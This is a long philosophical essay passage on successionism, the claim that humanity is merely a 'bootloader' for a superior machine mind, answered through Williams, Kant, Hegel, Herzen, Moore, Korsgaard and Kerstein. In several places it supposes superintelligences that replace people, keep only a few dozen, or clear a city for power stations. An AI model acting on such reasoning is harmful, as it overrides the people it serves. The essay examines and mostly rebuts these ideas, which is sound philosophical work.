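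Williams's main opponents think favouring humans is "speciesism", the charge Larry Page made against Musk. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the philosopher Peter Singer credited the word to Richard Ryder, whose work on animals had inspired him, and used the idea in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer thinks we should consider a being's actual characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than its species, because favouring someone for being human is no better than favouring someone for being white.

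Williams replies that favoring humans doesn't work in the same way as racism or sexism. When racists or sexists were challenged to justify themselves, they had to give further reasons, and what they said about the minds of black people or women was false. But when we hear that people are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking what they can do, and nobody justifies the rescue by adding that humans have literature. If someone did, Williams would ask why literature should count for more than the astonishing variety of insects, and he suspects that the answer would only express our liking for human things.

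Williams also points out that victims of racism can speak for themselves. Someone who thinks the only question about another race is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. Williams thinks that this is the only question there could be about other animals, because they can't ask for or understand justifications.

Critics including Singer and Julian Savulescu were not persuaded. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against Savulescu's complaints that he plays down speciesism's similarity to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. The complaint about arbitrariness is weaker than it looks. Nobody chooses her parents either, and she isn't prejudiced if she visits them more often than she visits other people's. But this kind of loyalty doesn't allow her to steal from other people's parents to benefit her own.

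Thinking machines would be a harder case for Williams than animals are, because they might be able to argue with us. He recognized this, and ended the essay with aliens who can do so. In one version, the aliens are reasonable and kind, and have far more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that species like ours are too attached to their own ways, and they propose to painlessly cure us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans want to collaborate, and others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity".

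Williams then imagines a harsher verdict, in which the wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that humans can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who have promised to follow only principles that any rational being would share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't just another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

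A racist could ask the same question, and Williams knew how often appeals to loyalty come with lies and violence. So the question can't settle the matter. But people can refuse to be removed without thinking the aliens are worthless. A woman who won't let surgeons kill her healthy son to save five strangers can still believe the strangers matter. She only has to deny that an impartial calculation gives the surgeons a right to kill him.

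One reader of Schwitzgebel's essay takes loyalty much further. He thinks it would be moral to exterminate cows if a mutation turned them into brilliant inventors who might overthrow us. Kant would object that cows who could think about their duties would be persons. Williams gives the reader some support, since he says it would be crazy to debate the rights of aliens who wanted to eat us. But Williams is describing defence against attackers, and these cows haven't attacked anyone.

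The worth that Williams describes never depended on human superiority, so a superior mind couldn't remove it. But his view gives people almost no argument to offer the machine. A Kantian can argue to a rational superintelligence that treating people as tools would be wrong, whereas Williams's call to stand together is addressed to other humans, and the machine might have loyalties of its own.

### Humanism since 2022

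Organized humanists now combine several of these ideas. Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), also known as the Amsterdam Declaration, affirms "the worth and dignity of the individual" and says that morality needs no source outside humanity. But it grounds morality in the ability of living things to suffer and flourish, and accepts a duty of care to all sentient beings, so humans are not the only ends on this view. If a machine could suffer, the reasoning behind that duty would seem to cover it, although some might argue that the phrase "living things" excludes machines.

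The declaration also says that science provides the means while "human values must define the ends". This makes sense in a world where only humans discuss their values. A sentient superintelligence could reasonably ask why human values should define its ends as well, and the declaration doesn't answer that question.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that calling a machine superhuman hides the things about being human that we care about and encourages people to value human agency less. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, at a conference in September 2023, how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. "Aren't *we* more than that?" she asked. She agrees with Bengio that powerful AI systems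 can be dangerous and need better regulation.

Treating people as ends in themselves is close to Kant's contrast between price and dignity. A machine can be worth more than a nurse if we measure her only by how many charts she can read in an hour, but reading charts faster doesn't make it worth more if we also count her patience with a frightened person at three in the morning.

The other half of Vallor's case, that AI is "dark inside", is less secure. She may be right that the systems of 2024 had no experiences, but nobody can be certain about later ones. Her description of AI as tools that answer questions and paint pictures is also out of date. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe AI agents in 2026 that pursue complex tasks for long periods and adjust their plans along the way. Humanists shouldn't base human dignity on the limits of earlier AI systems.

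After her evening among the successionists, Samuel called for a new kind of humanism. In her Vox essay, she agrees with Williams that value is always value to someone, and adds that "we're valuable to us". But she thinks the successionists are right that humans won't look the same in a thousand or a million years. Farming has already changed the shape of our jaws, and brain implants and gene editing could change far more. Humanists who base our worth on a fixed set of human traits can't say which changes to welcome. Samuel counts Pope Leo among them for his plea to "remain profoundly human", and calls their view "the naive version of humanism", a phrase she borrows from Vallor.

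Samuel is a little unfair to the older humanism, since Pico had already said that humans have no fixed nature. But Pico imagined each person shaping himself, while a parent who edits an embryo's genes shapes someone else, and a company that builds a successor shapes the future for everybody. Her principle also leaves it unclear who "we" are. Descendants who gradually became very different from us might still be part of "us", as great-grandchildren are, but a machine that nobody had grown into probably wouldn't be.

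Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves can be applied to technology that changes them. A change respects people as ends if they can understand it and refuse it. A deaf woman who decides to have a cochlear implant is using technology for her own purpose. A biologist told Samuel that AI should direct human evolution. His plan might produce better minds than ours, but most people would have no say in it and would be left out of the result.

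## For whose sake is progress supposed to happen?

Humanists say that nobody should be merely a means, but many of them have also believed in progress, and most people in stories of progress seem to be merely a means. Most of those who drained the marshes and fought for the vote died before the benefits arrived. A successionist can therefore claim that intelligent machines would be one more generation to benefit from the work of those before them.

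### Condorcet's consolation

Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* is the plainest story of this kind. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote it in 1793 while hiding from the revolutionary government. He reasons that if scientists can predict nature from its laws, philosophers can predict human affairs from past experience, as long as they claim no more certainty than their observations support. He hopes for an end to inequality between nations, more equality within each nation, and a real improvement in human beings themselves.

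In the last pages, reprinted in an older translation as *Progress, Guaranteed*, Condorcet predicts equal rights for women, an end to wars of conquest and much better medicine. He also expects average lifespan to keep rising "indefinitely", but doesn't know in which of two senses. The average might approach a ceiling without ever reaching it, as 80, 90, 95 and 97.5 approach 100, or it might eventually pass any number we name.

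For Condorcet, humanity both makes these improvements and benefits from them. He also thinks that what people owe later generations is happiness, and he calls it "puerile" to want to fill the earth with useless and wretched mortals. He would presumably have disagreed with anyone who judged the future by how many minds it contained.

But the word "humanity" makes the arrangement sound fairer than it is, because the people who do the work and the people who enjoy the results are mostly different people. Condorcet himself did the work without enjoying the results. He ends with a philosopher who grieves over the crimes around him but takes comfort in the future he has helped to bring about. The philosopher "unites himself in imagination" with people who have regained their rights, forgets his persecutors, and becomes the companion of "wiser and more fortunate beings". He has worked for the freedom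 and equality of people, so although that last phrase could by itself describe machines, a world without people isn't the one he has been imagining.

### Kant's building and Hegel's slaughter-bench

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argues that reason needs so much practice and instruction that nobody lives long enough to develop it fully. Only the species can do that, with each generation passing on what it has learned. In the third of the essay's nine theses, he acknowledges that this is unfair. Earlier generations seem to toil "only for the sake of the later", and only the last one will have the luck to live in the building that all the others worked on. He calls this puzzling but necessary if rational beings are to perfect their capacities when each of them dies "while the species is immortal".

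This explains why the arrangement is unavoidable, but it gives the builders little, mainly credit. Kant thinks people received hands and reason, but no horns or claws, so that they would have only themselves to thank for whatever they achieved. He writes as if nature cared more about their self-respect than their comfort.

A year later Kant forbade treating anyone merely as a means. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the plan in the essay is nature's, and no ruler may use it to justify working his subjects to death for posterity. Kant also offers the plan as a "guiding thread" for making sense of history, without claiming to have proved that it exists.

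Kant's answer depends on the species lasting, so a machine heir would undermine it. If humans died out as the building was finished, its occupants would not belong to the species that built it. A machine might not even need generations. In a footnote, Kant wonders whether on other planets each individual can fulfil his destiny in his own lifetime, whereas among us "only the race can hope to attain it". A machine that never aged might be like those aliens. A successionist could reply that the species that matters is the class of all rational beings, which could include machines. But the essay is about how human capacities develop, and a machine's reasoning, however brilliant, doesn't develop anyone else's, just as using a calculator doesn't improve a person's arithmetic.

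G. W. F. Hegel, who lectured on history in Berlin in the 1820s, was blunter about the harm people suffer as history progresses. His lectures, translated as *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, describe history as the growth of people's awareness that they are free. In his account, people in the ancient despotisms knew only that one person was free, those in Greece and Rome knew that some were, and those in Christian Europe know that everyone is. He calls history a "slaughter-bench" on which the happiness of peoples and the virtue of individuals have been sacrificed, and asks what the sacrifices were for.

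His answer is that they were for freedom. People follow their own passions, and these produce something that nobody intended, which he calls the "cunning of reason". He compares this to building a house. The builders use wind to fan the fire that melts their iron, and the finished house then keeps the wind out. Great men are used in the same way. Once they had achieved their object, they fell away "like empty hulls from the kernel". Alexander died young, Caesar was murdered and Napoleon was sent to St Helena. This idea is very close to the bootloader metaphor, and it predates computers by more than a century.

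But although Hegel can tolerate the sacrifice of people's happiness, he won't class people as mere means, because their capacity for morality, ethics and religion isn't subordinate to anything. A mere means has no share in the end it serves, as the wind has no share in the house it helps to build. People share in the aim of history because that aim is awareness of freedom, and anyone who knows she is free has already achieved some of it.

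This protects people less than it seems to, because Hegel says a little later that a human being has all his worth "only through the State", which would seem to leave a refugee without any. But his reservation suggests a good test for the bootloader view, which is whether people could understand and partly achieve what the greater intelligence pursued. They could share in an end such as freedom or knowledge, but if no human could follow the end, they would be only a means to it, like the wind used in building the house.

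Condorcet and Hegel both count their own people among the leaders of historical progress. Condorcet's most enlightened peoples are the French and the "AngloAmericans", and Hegel credits the "German nations" with first learning that everyone is free. The successionist is unusual in expecting his own kind to be replaced, unless he thinks he will become a machine himself. This may be a sign of sincerity, but it leaves him with less to offer his listeners.

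### Three protests

Alexander Herzen, a Russian socialist, saw the revolution of 1848 fail in Paris and wrote *From the Other Shore* about it. One of its speakers asks whether we want to condemn everyone alive today to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Caryatids are the stone women who hold up the roofs of some Greek temples. *The Invisible Future* (2025), an essay on Herzen's book, quotes the line and disputes its usual interpretation.

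That interpretation comes from the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who described Herzen in The New York Review of Books in 1979 as an enemy of everyone who sacrifices people to Progress, Equality or any other grand abstraction. Part of the argument he finds in Herzen is that the suffering is certain but the happiness meant to justify it may never come, so people need nearer ends, such as "the laborer's daily wage, or pleasure in the work performed". This argument is even stronger against sacrifices for a machine heir, because people know that their great-grandchildren can be happy but not whether a machine can.

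*The Invisible Future* points out that the speaker who complains about caryatids also looks forward to a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty will die together. He says that every age is "an aim achieved, not a means", with its own good that perishes with it. Roman aristocrats gained little from the spread of Christianity, and he thinks we needn't regret the end of their world. The essay's reading of this passage is persuasive, though it accepts that elsewhere Herzen sounds more like Berlin's version of him, for example when he writes that "the republic is for man, not man for the republic".

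It isn't enough to insist that every generation is an end in itself, because a successionist could borrow the speaker's argument and say that humanity was worth having for its own sake, that its time is over, and that nothing has gone wrong. A concert is worth hearing for its own sake, and nobody complains when it finishes. But a generation is made up of people, who can be wronged when someone else decides that their time is up.

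In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov says he hasn't suffered merely to "manure the soil of the future harmony for somebody else". He wants to be there when everyone finds out what it was all for. Resurrection would satisfy this demand, but not his further objection. He describes a general who set his hounds on an eight-year-old serf boy for hurting a dog's paw with a stone. Ivan says no future harmony could be worth that, even if he rose from the dead and joined in the praise himself, so he returns his ticket to it. He asks his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, whether he would make everyone happy for ever if it meant torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he wouldn't, and that he can't believe people would accept happiness on those terms.

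Alyosha's second answer is awkward for Faggella's hope of a worthy successor. A mind good enough to deserve such a sacrifice would probably refuse it, and one that accepted it without misgivings would be less worthy. But Ivan objects to cruelty, so he would need a different argument if people simply had fewer children and the last of them died in comfort, looked after by machines.

John Rawls took up the complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He quotes Herzen's remark that human development involves "a kind of chronological unfairness", because later people profit from the labour of earlier ones without making the same sacrifices, and mentions Kant's puzzle. Rawls thinks the feeling is natural but mistaken. We can help people in 2200, but they can't help us. Nobody can change that, so it is neither just nor unjust. However, the amount that each generation has to give up for the next can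 be unjust.

Rawls works out how much each generation should save for later ones by imagining people who choose a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belong to. He thinks they would agree to save until just institutions were secure, after which nobody would have to save more. They would reject a rule that kept early generations poor to make later ones very rich, though he thinks utilitarians may have to accept such a rule. He also denies that the last generation gives the process its purpose. In his view, each generation has its own aims, and none is subordinate to another.

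We could extend his test by supposing that the people choosing don't know whether they will be humans or machines. If they wanted the best average result, and the machines would be numerous and happy, they might agree to sacrifice the humans. But Rawls thinks people in this position wouldn't gamble with their most basic interests, so they would have good reason to refuse. The extension is less secure than the original, though, because the rule they chose would also affect whether the machines ever existed.

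### Man as a bridge

Friedrich Nietzsche praised people for what Herzen's speaker complained about. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd that what is great in man is that he is "a bridge and not an end". He calls man a rope between the animals and the *Übermensch*, or overman, who will find us as laughable as we find apes. Zarathustra loves those who sacrifice themselves so that the overman may live, and despises the "last man", who wants only comfort and believes he has invented happiness. The crowd asks for the last man instead. His life would be roughly that of Butler's contented humans, who live like well-kept dogs among the machines.

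Nietzsche was asking what type of human being we should want, although this passage sounds like approval of humanity as a bootloader. In *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, he distinguishes that question from what should replace humanity in the sequence of living beings, and he dismisses progress as a modern and false idea. He also says there that man *is* an end. The English word "end" translates two different German words here, *Zweck* (a purpose) in *Zarathustra* and *Ende* (a stopping point) in *The Antichrist*.

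The people Zarathustra admires also choose a hard goal and give themselves to it. A person whose old emails are used to train a computer does not become a bridge in this sense. Nietzsche offers ordinary people little comfort, however, since he was willing to see most of them serve a few higher human beings.

In Julian Huxley's account, humanity itself becomes something greater. Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO, thought people should direct the cosmic process, which his grandfather T. H. Huxley had told them to fight. His essay "Transhumanism" (1957) compares man to someone suddenly made managing director of the business of evolution, without being asked and without being able to refuse. Huxley writes that humanity could transcend itself and enter a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man. He defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but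 transcending himself" by realizing new possibilities of his own nature.

Huxley, like Condorcet, makes humanity both the author and the beneficiary of progress, and Condorcet had also hoped that people's natural faculties would improve. But Huxley's comparison with Peking man weakens his case. Peking man probably wasn't our direct ancestor, and he had no share in later achievements such as vaccines or the moon landings. If our successors are that different from us, Huxley's claim that man will remain man needs a good deal of support. His metaphor of humanity as a managing director is also incomplete, because it leaves out the owners a director works for and the staff who follow his orders. Huxley supported eugenics, so in practice some people would have decided what others should become.

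### Could people identify with a machine heir?

Slavoj Žižek (2024) illustrates the hidden harm of progress with a scene from the film *The Prestige*. A magician makes a small bird disappear by flattening its cage, then produces a living bird from his hand. A boy in the audience isn't convinced, because he thinks the living bird must be the dead bird's brother. The boy is right, and the magician later throws the squashed bird into the trash with many others.

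Progress consoles people in a similar way. The audience is happy because they take the second bird for the first, and Condorcet's philosopher is happy because he sees the people of the future as on his side, so their success is partly his. Without this connection, he would only have learned that some strangers would be luckier than he was. People can feel connected to their successors through descent, shared projects, shared values and the hope of gratitude, and each of these works differently when the heir is a machine.

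Most people feel strongly connected to their descendants. A grandmother who saves for her granddaughter's education doesn't think anyone is using her. Moravec relied on this feeling when he called machines our children, and adoption shows that parents and children don't need to share genes. But adoptive parents spend years looking after a child, and most people will have spent no time raising a superintelligence. The engineers who built it might feel like its parents, but a bus driver in Lima would have no reason to. Even a biological descendant ten generations from now may carry none of the grandmother's DNA, so if she cares about people in the twenty-fourth century, something else must connect her to them.

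That could be a shared project. A mathematician who spends her life on a problem may be delighted that someone will eventually solve it, and may not mind much if a machine does. A machine could also finish exploring the planets or deciphering an ancient script. But many projects need people. If a doctor has worked for thirty years to cure a disease so that children won't die of it, a world with neither the disease nor children wouldn't achieve that goal. A village choir also needs people to sing in it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our activities depend in some way on people living after us. If so, a machine could inherit fewer of our projects than its admirers suppose.

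Shared values are a more promising connection. People already tolerate large differences in values. The masons who built the medieval cathedrals would be horrified by the views of most of the tourists who visit them, but they might still be pleased that the tourists come. A machine that was honest and kind, and loved music, could be closer in values to a particular person than some of her descendants will be. But a machine that shared most people's values would think that people shouldn't be thrown away, so the more fully it shared those values, the less likely it would be to replace anyone against their will.

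People also like to think that they will be remembered with gratitude. Kant expected later generations to judge earlier governments by what they had done for or against world citizenship, and he thought that rulers could win lasting fame only by serving that goal. A machine could remember much better than human descendants, and might keep the name of everyone who ever lived, but remembering people isn't the same as being grateful to them. If a son inherits his mother's farm, makes a moving speech about her sacrifices and then turns her out of the house, his speech is worth very little. A machine's thanks to humanity for its existence would likewise mean little unless it treated the people still living well.

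A successionist might answer that people can learn to identify with almost anyone. VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* quotes Kant's advice that children should "learn to rejoice at the world's progress", even when it doesn't benefit them or their country. People have extended their sympathy before, from the tribe to the nation and beyond, so perhaps they can extend it to machines. They may well be able to, but it is much easier to be happy for someone than to be happy to be replaced by them. A child can be glad that a distant country has ended a famine without wanting her own country to disappear.

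It seems that people could reasonably identify with a machine that carried on their work, shared their values and treated them gratefully. But such a machine would also look after people, so humans would be among those who benefit, which is close to Condorcet's account of progress. Identifying with a machine offers the least consolation if the machine would discard people, which is when they would need consolation most.

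### Is progress providence without God?

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that belief in progress came from the Jewish and Christian hope of salvation. The Greeks and Romans had mostly thought that history, like nature, moved in cycles of growth and decay, whereas Jews and Christians expected it to lead to a future fulfilment. In his view, modern thinkers stopped believing in the God who had promised this fulfilment but went on expecting it.

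The texts above give him good evidence. Kant calls his history a justification "of Nature – or, better, of Providence", and Hegel says outright that history is the carrying out of God's plan. Even Condorcet, who wanted to be rid of superstition, gives his philosopher an "asylum" that seems rather like heaven, where the memory of his persecutors can't follow him.

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that a resemblance doesn't show where an idea came from. Christians expected God to break into history from outside and end it, whereas believers in progress expect things to get better through what people are already doing. Blumenberg thought the idea of progress grew out of ordinary experience. Astronomers, for example, had to compare observations made over centuries, so they knew they were contributing to work that nobody could finish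 alone. He granted that Christianity had left people with the question of what history as a whole is for. He argued that when they no longer trusted the Christian answer, they tried to answer the question with a modest idea about improving knowledge, which was never suited to answering it.

If Löwith is right, believers in progress have weak grounds for thinking it happens for their sake. In the Christian version of the story, people could expect to benefit because God cared about them. Without God, the same story no longer includes a promise that it will end well for humans. Verdon's "will of the universe" would then be a late version of this story, with a direction and a destination but nobody in charge who cares what happens to people along the way.

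If Blumenberg is right, progress never needed a hero, so people can lose that role without losing much. People invented vaccines because they didn't want their children to die of smallpox, and the vaccines were worth having whatever happened later. Successionists then have no grand story to continue, and have to argue for their machines as they would for any other proposal, by showing who would gain and who would lose.

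Blumenberg also thought it dangerous to believe that history has a final goal, because anyone who claimed to know the goal could treat everyone else as a means to it. If progress has no end, every generation will eventually be overtaken, which is a little sad, but no generation can claim that all the earlier ones existed for its sake. A superintelligence that expected better minds to come after it couldn't claim this either.

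## Can something be a means and still matter for its own sake?

Believers in progress have always accepted that people are means to other ends, since progress requires their work. Step 3 of the argument for a loss of meaning is the stronger claim that people are *only* a means. Philosophers distinguish these two claims in several ways.

### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and judging whether its existence would be good. Money fails this test because a universe containing only banknotes would be no better than an empty one. Moore thought that affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty pass, and that nothing else we know of has nearly as much value.

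One mistake he wanted to prevent was thinking that something must be good in itself because we can't do without it. Davis's Arena essay could lead readers into this mistake when it stresses that no greater mind could have got started without humans. Sand, the raw material of silicon chips, was also necessary, but that doesn't make it good in itself.

The test also works in humanity's favour. It can be applied to an imagined universe in which humanity survives for half a million years, and people fall in love and sing to their children, but the species dies out without ever building a computer. Their lives contain a good deal more joy than misery. If this universe is better than an empty one, then human life has value that doesn't come from any successor, and step 3 is false. Anyone who accepts step 3 must say that both universes are equally worthless, and few people would say that of a universe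 that contained people they loved.

Moore also says that we can't judge how good something is unless we have it before our minds, so we aren't entitled to claim or deny that something we can't imagine would be better than what we can. Faggella told his audience that AI might experience bliss that no human can imagine. By Moore's standard, he can't know that it would be better than a happy marriage. He could answer that he only means much more of a bliss we already know, but humans can imagine that.

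Moore also thought that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. He complained that philosophers look for the single best thing and forget that two goods together may be better than either alone, even when one is plainly inferior. So even if a superintelligence is much better than humanity, the best universe might contain both.

But Moore's view doesn't give people much security. The things that pass his test are affection and enjoyment, and he says the point of every duty is to bring about as much of them as possible. A machine that loved more deeply and appreciated Beethoven more fully than we do would add more of both. The test is good evidence that humans aren't only a means, but it doesn't show how much they matter compared with something else.

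In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) later defined intrinsic value as value that depends solely on a thing's own nature. A change in circumstances alone therefore can't alter a thing's intrinsic value, and anything exactly like it has the same amount. He contrasts this with the idea that "better" just means "favoured by evolution". Being better in this sense would be objective, since we could count the survivors, but it wouldn't be intrinsic, because which type survives depends on circumstances, as in T. H. Huxley's example of the lichens.

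### Two distinctions

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that the traditional view, which equates valuing a thing for its own sake with valuing it for its own nature, conflates two distinctions. The first is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from something else. The second is between final goods, which people value for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which people value for the sake of something else. The two distinctions can combine in four ways.

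| | Intrinsic: from the thing's own nature | Extrinsic: from its relations to other things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final: worth having for its own sake | The pleasure of a friend's company | The pen with which Abraham Lincoln freed slaves; a grandmother's ring |
| Instrumental: worth having for what it brings about | Empty | Penicillin |

The lower left cell is empty because what a thing brings about always depends partly on its surroundings. Penicillin would have the same chemical structure in a world without bacteria, but it would cure nobody there. Something with intrinsic value can still be useful. A walk with a friend can be both enjoyable and good for the heart, which gives it two values that belong in different cells. Humans could have values in all three occupied cells at once.

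Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, separates the value a thing *has* from the way people *value* it, which matters for the bootloader view. Penicillin was useful for thousands of years before anybody knew, so a thing can have instrumental value without anyone recognising it. People can also value a thing in a way that doesn't match the value it has. A miser values money for its own sake, although its value is instrumental, and a schemer values a woman only as a means to his plans, although she has intrinsic value.

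If we read the table's rows as ways of *valuing* things, the schemer's way of valuing the woman goes in the empty cell. The bootloader view might belong there too. A machine or a successionist may well value people only for what they produce, but this would be a fact about the machine or the successionist, and it wouldn't settle whether people have any other value.

### The pen, the dress and the coat

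The most surprising cell is the upper right one, where a thing is worth having for its own sake because of its relation to something else. Kagan (1998) argues in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that even usefulness can be such a relation. (Kagan calls final value "intrinsic", which is common but confusing.) His best-known example is the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen was useful only briefly, in 1863. It would probably be worth nothing without that history, but Kagan suggests that it now has value for its own sake because of what it did, and that the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it.

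Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that people value the dress only as a means of feeling close to her, and reply by comparing it to an untouched wilderness. We would still value the wilderness even if we could never go there, so we don't value it as a means of contact with anything.

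Korsgaard's examples include mink coats, fine china and enamelled frying pans. Someone may long for a mink coat for its own sake and refuse to swap it for a warmer plastic parka. But nobody would care about coats if people didn't get cold, so the coat's value for its own sake depends on coats being useful.

The pen keeps its value after its job is done because that value comes from its history, whereas the coat has value only while coats are useful. If humanity's final value were like the coat's, it would disappear once we were no longer useful to machines. But if helping to make a greater mind gave humanity value in the way that signing the Proclamation gave the pen value, that value would last. The bootloader story would then add to the worth of human beings, and it would be a mistake to feel diminished by it.

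This is a real but modest consolation, partly because it depends on what humanity helps to make. Tucker points out in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that nobody would prize Diana's dress in the same way if she had been a villain. If the greater mind filled the galaxy with misery, humanity would be more like a pen used to sign a death warrant.

Value of this kind also suits relics better than people. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe that each of Napoleon's hats may be worth less if many of them survive. Similarly, a machine that prized humans for their historic role might decide to keep only a few dozen. Curators also look after Lincoln's pen very carefully, but they don't do it for the pen's benefit. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, allows for this by asking a further question about anything with final value: do we have reason to act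 on *its* behalf? We have no such reason with a memento, even if it is worth keeping, but when a child is ill we have reason to help her for her sake.

Tucker goes further and denies that the pen has final value. He starts from the idea that a thing's final value can't depend on the value of anything else. If we ask why health is good, one answer is that it leads to happiness, but if we ask why happiness is good, there may be nothing else to point to. Kagan says that the pen has final value because it was useful, and it was useful because it helped to bring about something good, the freeing of slaves. So the pen's value depends on the value of freeing slaves and can't be final.

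Tucker thinks the pen has sentimental value instead, meaning it can stir the feelings of people who care about Lincoln. This value is neither final nor instrumental, and it is always value *for* someone. Langton similarly describes a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for the ring's own sake or for anything it does. A superintelligence might value humans this way, for the sake of its own origins. But it might also feel nothing about its origins, and on Tucker's account it wouldn't be overlooking anything.

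If Tucker is right, humanity lacks the extra value that Kagan's view might have given it, but Tucker's argument doesn't support step 3. Without its history, the pen is just an old pen, whereas a woman without her part in the history of computing still has her friendships, her sense of humour and her pain, none of which ever depended on the machine's value.

### Do people have value, or only facts about them?

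Some philosophers would say that all these examples misdescribe what has value. On their view, only states of affairs have final value. These are things we report with a "that" clause, such as *that Diana's dress still exists*. The dress's link to Diana is then part of the state, so the state is valuable because of its own contents, and the upper right cell of the table is empty. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give some of the motives for this view. When someone prefers an apple to an orange, she really prefers *eating* the apple, so preferences seem to be about states. Values are also much easier to add up if they all belong to the same kind of thing.

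They reply that this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that a wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that defenders of states can say which state matters in the case of the dress. It could be that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody deliberately destroys it. They trace the idea to an assumption that the only proper response to value is to prefer it or bring about more of it. But people also cherish, protect and respect things, and these are responses to the things themselves.

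This dispute could greatly affect what happens to people after a superintelligence exists. Suppose the valuable state is *that humans made a greater mind*. Once true, that stays true whether or not anyone is left alive, so a machine could fully honour this value while letting the last humans die. If people themselves are valuable, honouring their value includes looking after them.

A defender of states could answer that *that people are living happily* is also a valuable state, and that it requires living people. This is a fair answer, but it wrongly puts concern for the state before concern for the people. A daughter at her father's bedside cares about him first, and what she wants for him follows from that. She doesn't start with the thought that the world is better with him in it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote Elizabeth Anderson's observation that if he were gravely ill, the best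 expression of her love might be a wish that he die quickly. She would love him just as much, though she would be hoping for the opposite of what she usually wants.

### What "merely as a means" forbids

So far the question has been what value people have, but Kant's phrase "merely as a means" is about how someone *treats* them. A hammer has only instrumental value, so a carpenter does nothing wrong by treating it merely as a means. A kidnapper also treats his hostage merely as a means, but that doesn't reduce the hostage's value.

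Kant's readers disagree about what it takes to treat a person merely as a means. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues that it depends on the user's attitude. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods work best and ignores the animals' pain, while the other uses only painless methods, even though they are less effective. Both use the animals as a means, but only the first uses them *merely* as a means, because the second lets her concern for the animals limit what she does.

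Parfit then argues that the attitude alone doesn't make an act wrong. He imagines a gangster who regards the man selling him coffee as he would a vending machine, and would rob him if it were worth the trouble. It isn't, so he pays. His attitude is terrible, but he hasn't wronged anyone by buying coffee. Parfit thinks we also need to know whether the person is harmed.

In *How to Treat Persons* (2013), Samuel Kerstein pays more attention to the person being used. He asks, roughly, whether she could prevent the use by refusing to agree to it, and whether she could share the user's aim without acting against her own. If a man borrows money on a promise he knows he will break, the lender can do neither. She can't refuse a deal she doesn't know about, and she can't sensibly share the aim of never getting her money back. A bus passenger doesn't use the driver this way, because the driver knows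 what the passenger wants and took the job to provide it.

On either account, evolution can't treat anyone merely as a means, because it has no attitude, no aim that anyone could share and no way of asking for consent. The same is true of the growth of intelligence and of Verdon's "will of the universe". Saying that such a process uses people, as Hegel said that reason uses the passions, is a figure of speech. The evolution fairy that Davis imagines would be different, because she plans ahead and wants something. If humanity has only been part of a process that nobody planned, then nobody has wronged it, and people needn't feel used.

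The people who build a superintelligence can use others, because they have intentions, and so could a superintelligence with aims of its own. A company that trained a system on a translator's work in order to replace him, and gave him no chance to object, would come close to failing Kerstein's test. Neither the company nor the superintelligence could excuse using people by saying that the universe wanted it, because the universe has no intentions and they would be acting on their own.

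Kant's ban on using people merely as a means doesn't cover everything people might fear. If a superintelligence cleared a city to make room for power stations, it would be treating the inhabitants as an obstacle rather than a means, because its plan would work just as well if the site had been empty. Someone who thinks this is at least as bad as using them needs a principle that covers both cases, such as Kant's idea that persons have a worth that limits what anyone may do to them.

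### Why a purely instrumental standing expires

Suppose a superintelligence would be worth 1,000 units, only humans can make it, and human life is worth 50 units for its own sake. Nobody knows how to measure such things, and the numbers only illustrate how the two kinds of value work.

A thing's instrumental value is the difference it makes to the value of what follows. Before the machine exists, the future will contain the machine's 1,000 units of value if humans survive and none if they don't, so humans have an instrumental value of 1,000 − 0 = 1,000. Once the machine can run and repair itself, the future will contain those 1,000 units whether or not humans survive, so the instrumental value of humans is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

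| | Before the machine exists | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental value of humans | 1,000 | 0 |
| Final value of humans | 50 | 50 |
| What the world would lose without them | 1,050 | 50 |

According to step 3, the final value is zero. The loss of every human being would then subtract 1,000 units on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, although they would be the same people on both days. Purely instrumental standing comes entirely from the result, so it ends when the result no longer depends on the instrument.

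People's instrumental value may last longer if they remain useful as a backup. Musk has suggested that biological minds could serve as a "backstop". If there were a 1% chance that the machine would break down and need humans to restart it, their instrumental value would be 1% of 1,000, or 10, until the machine made a better backup.

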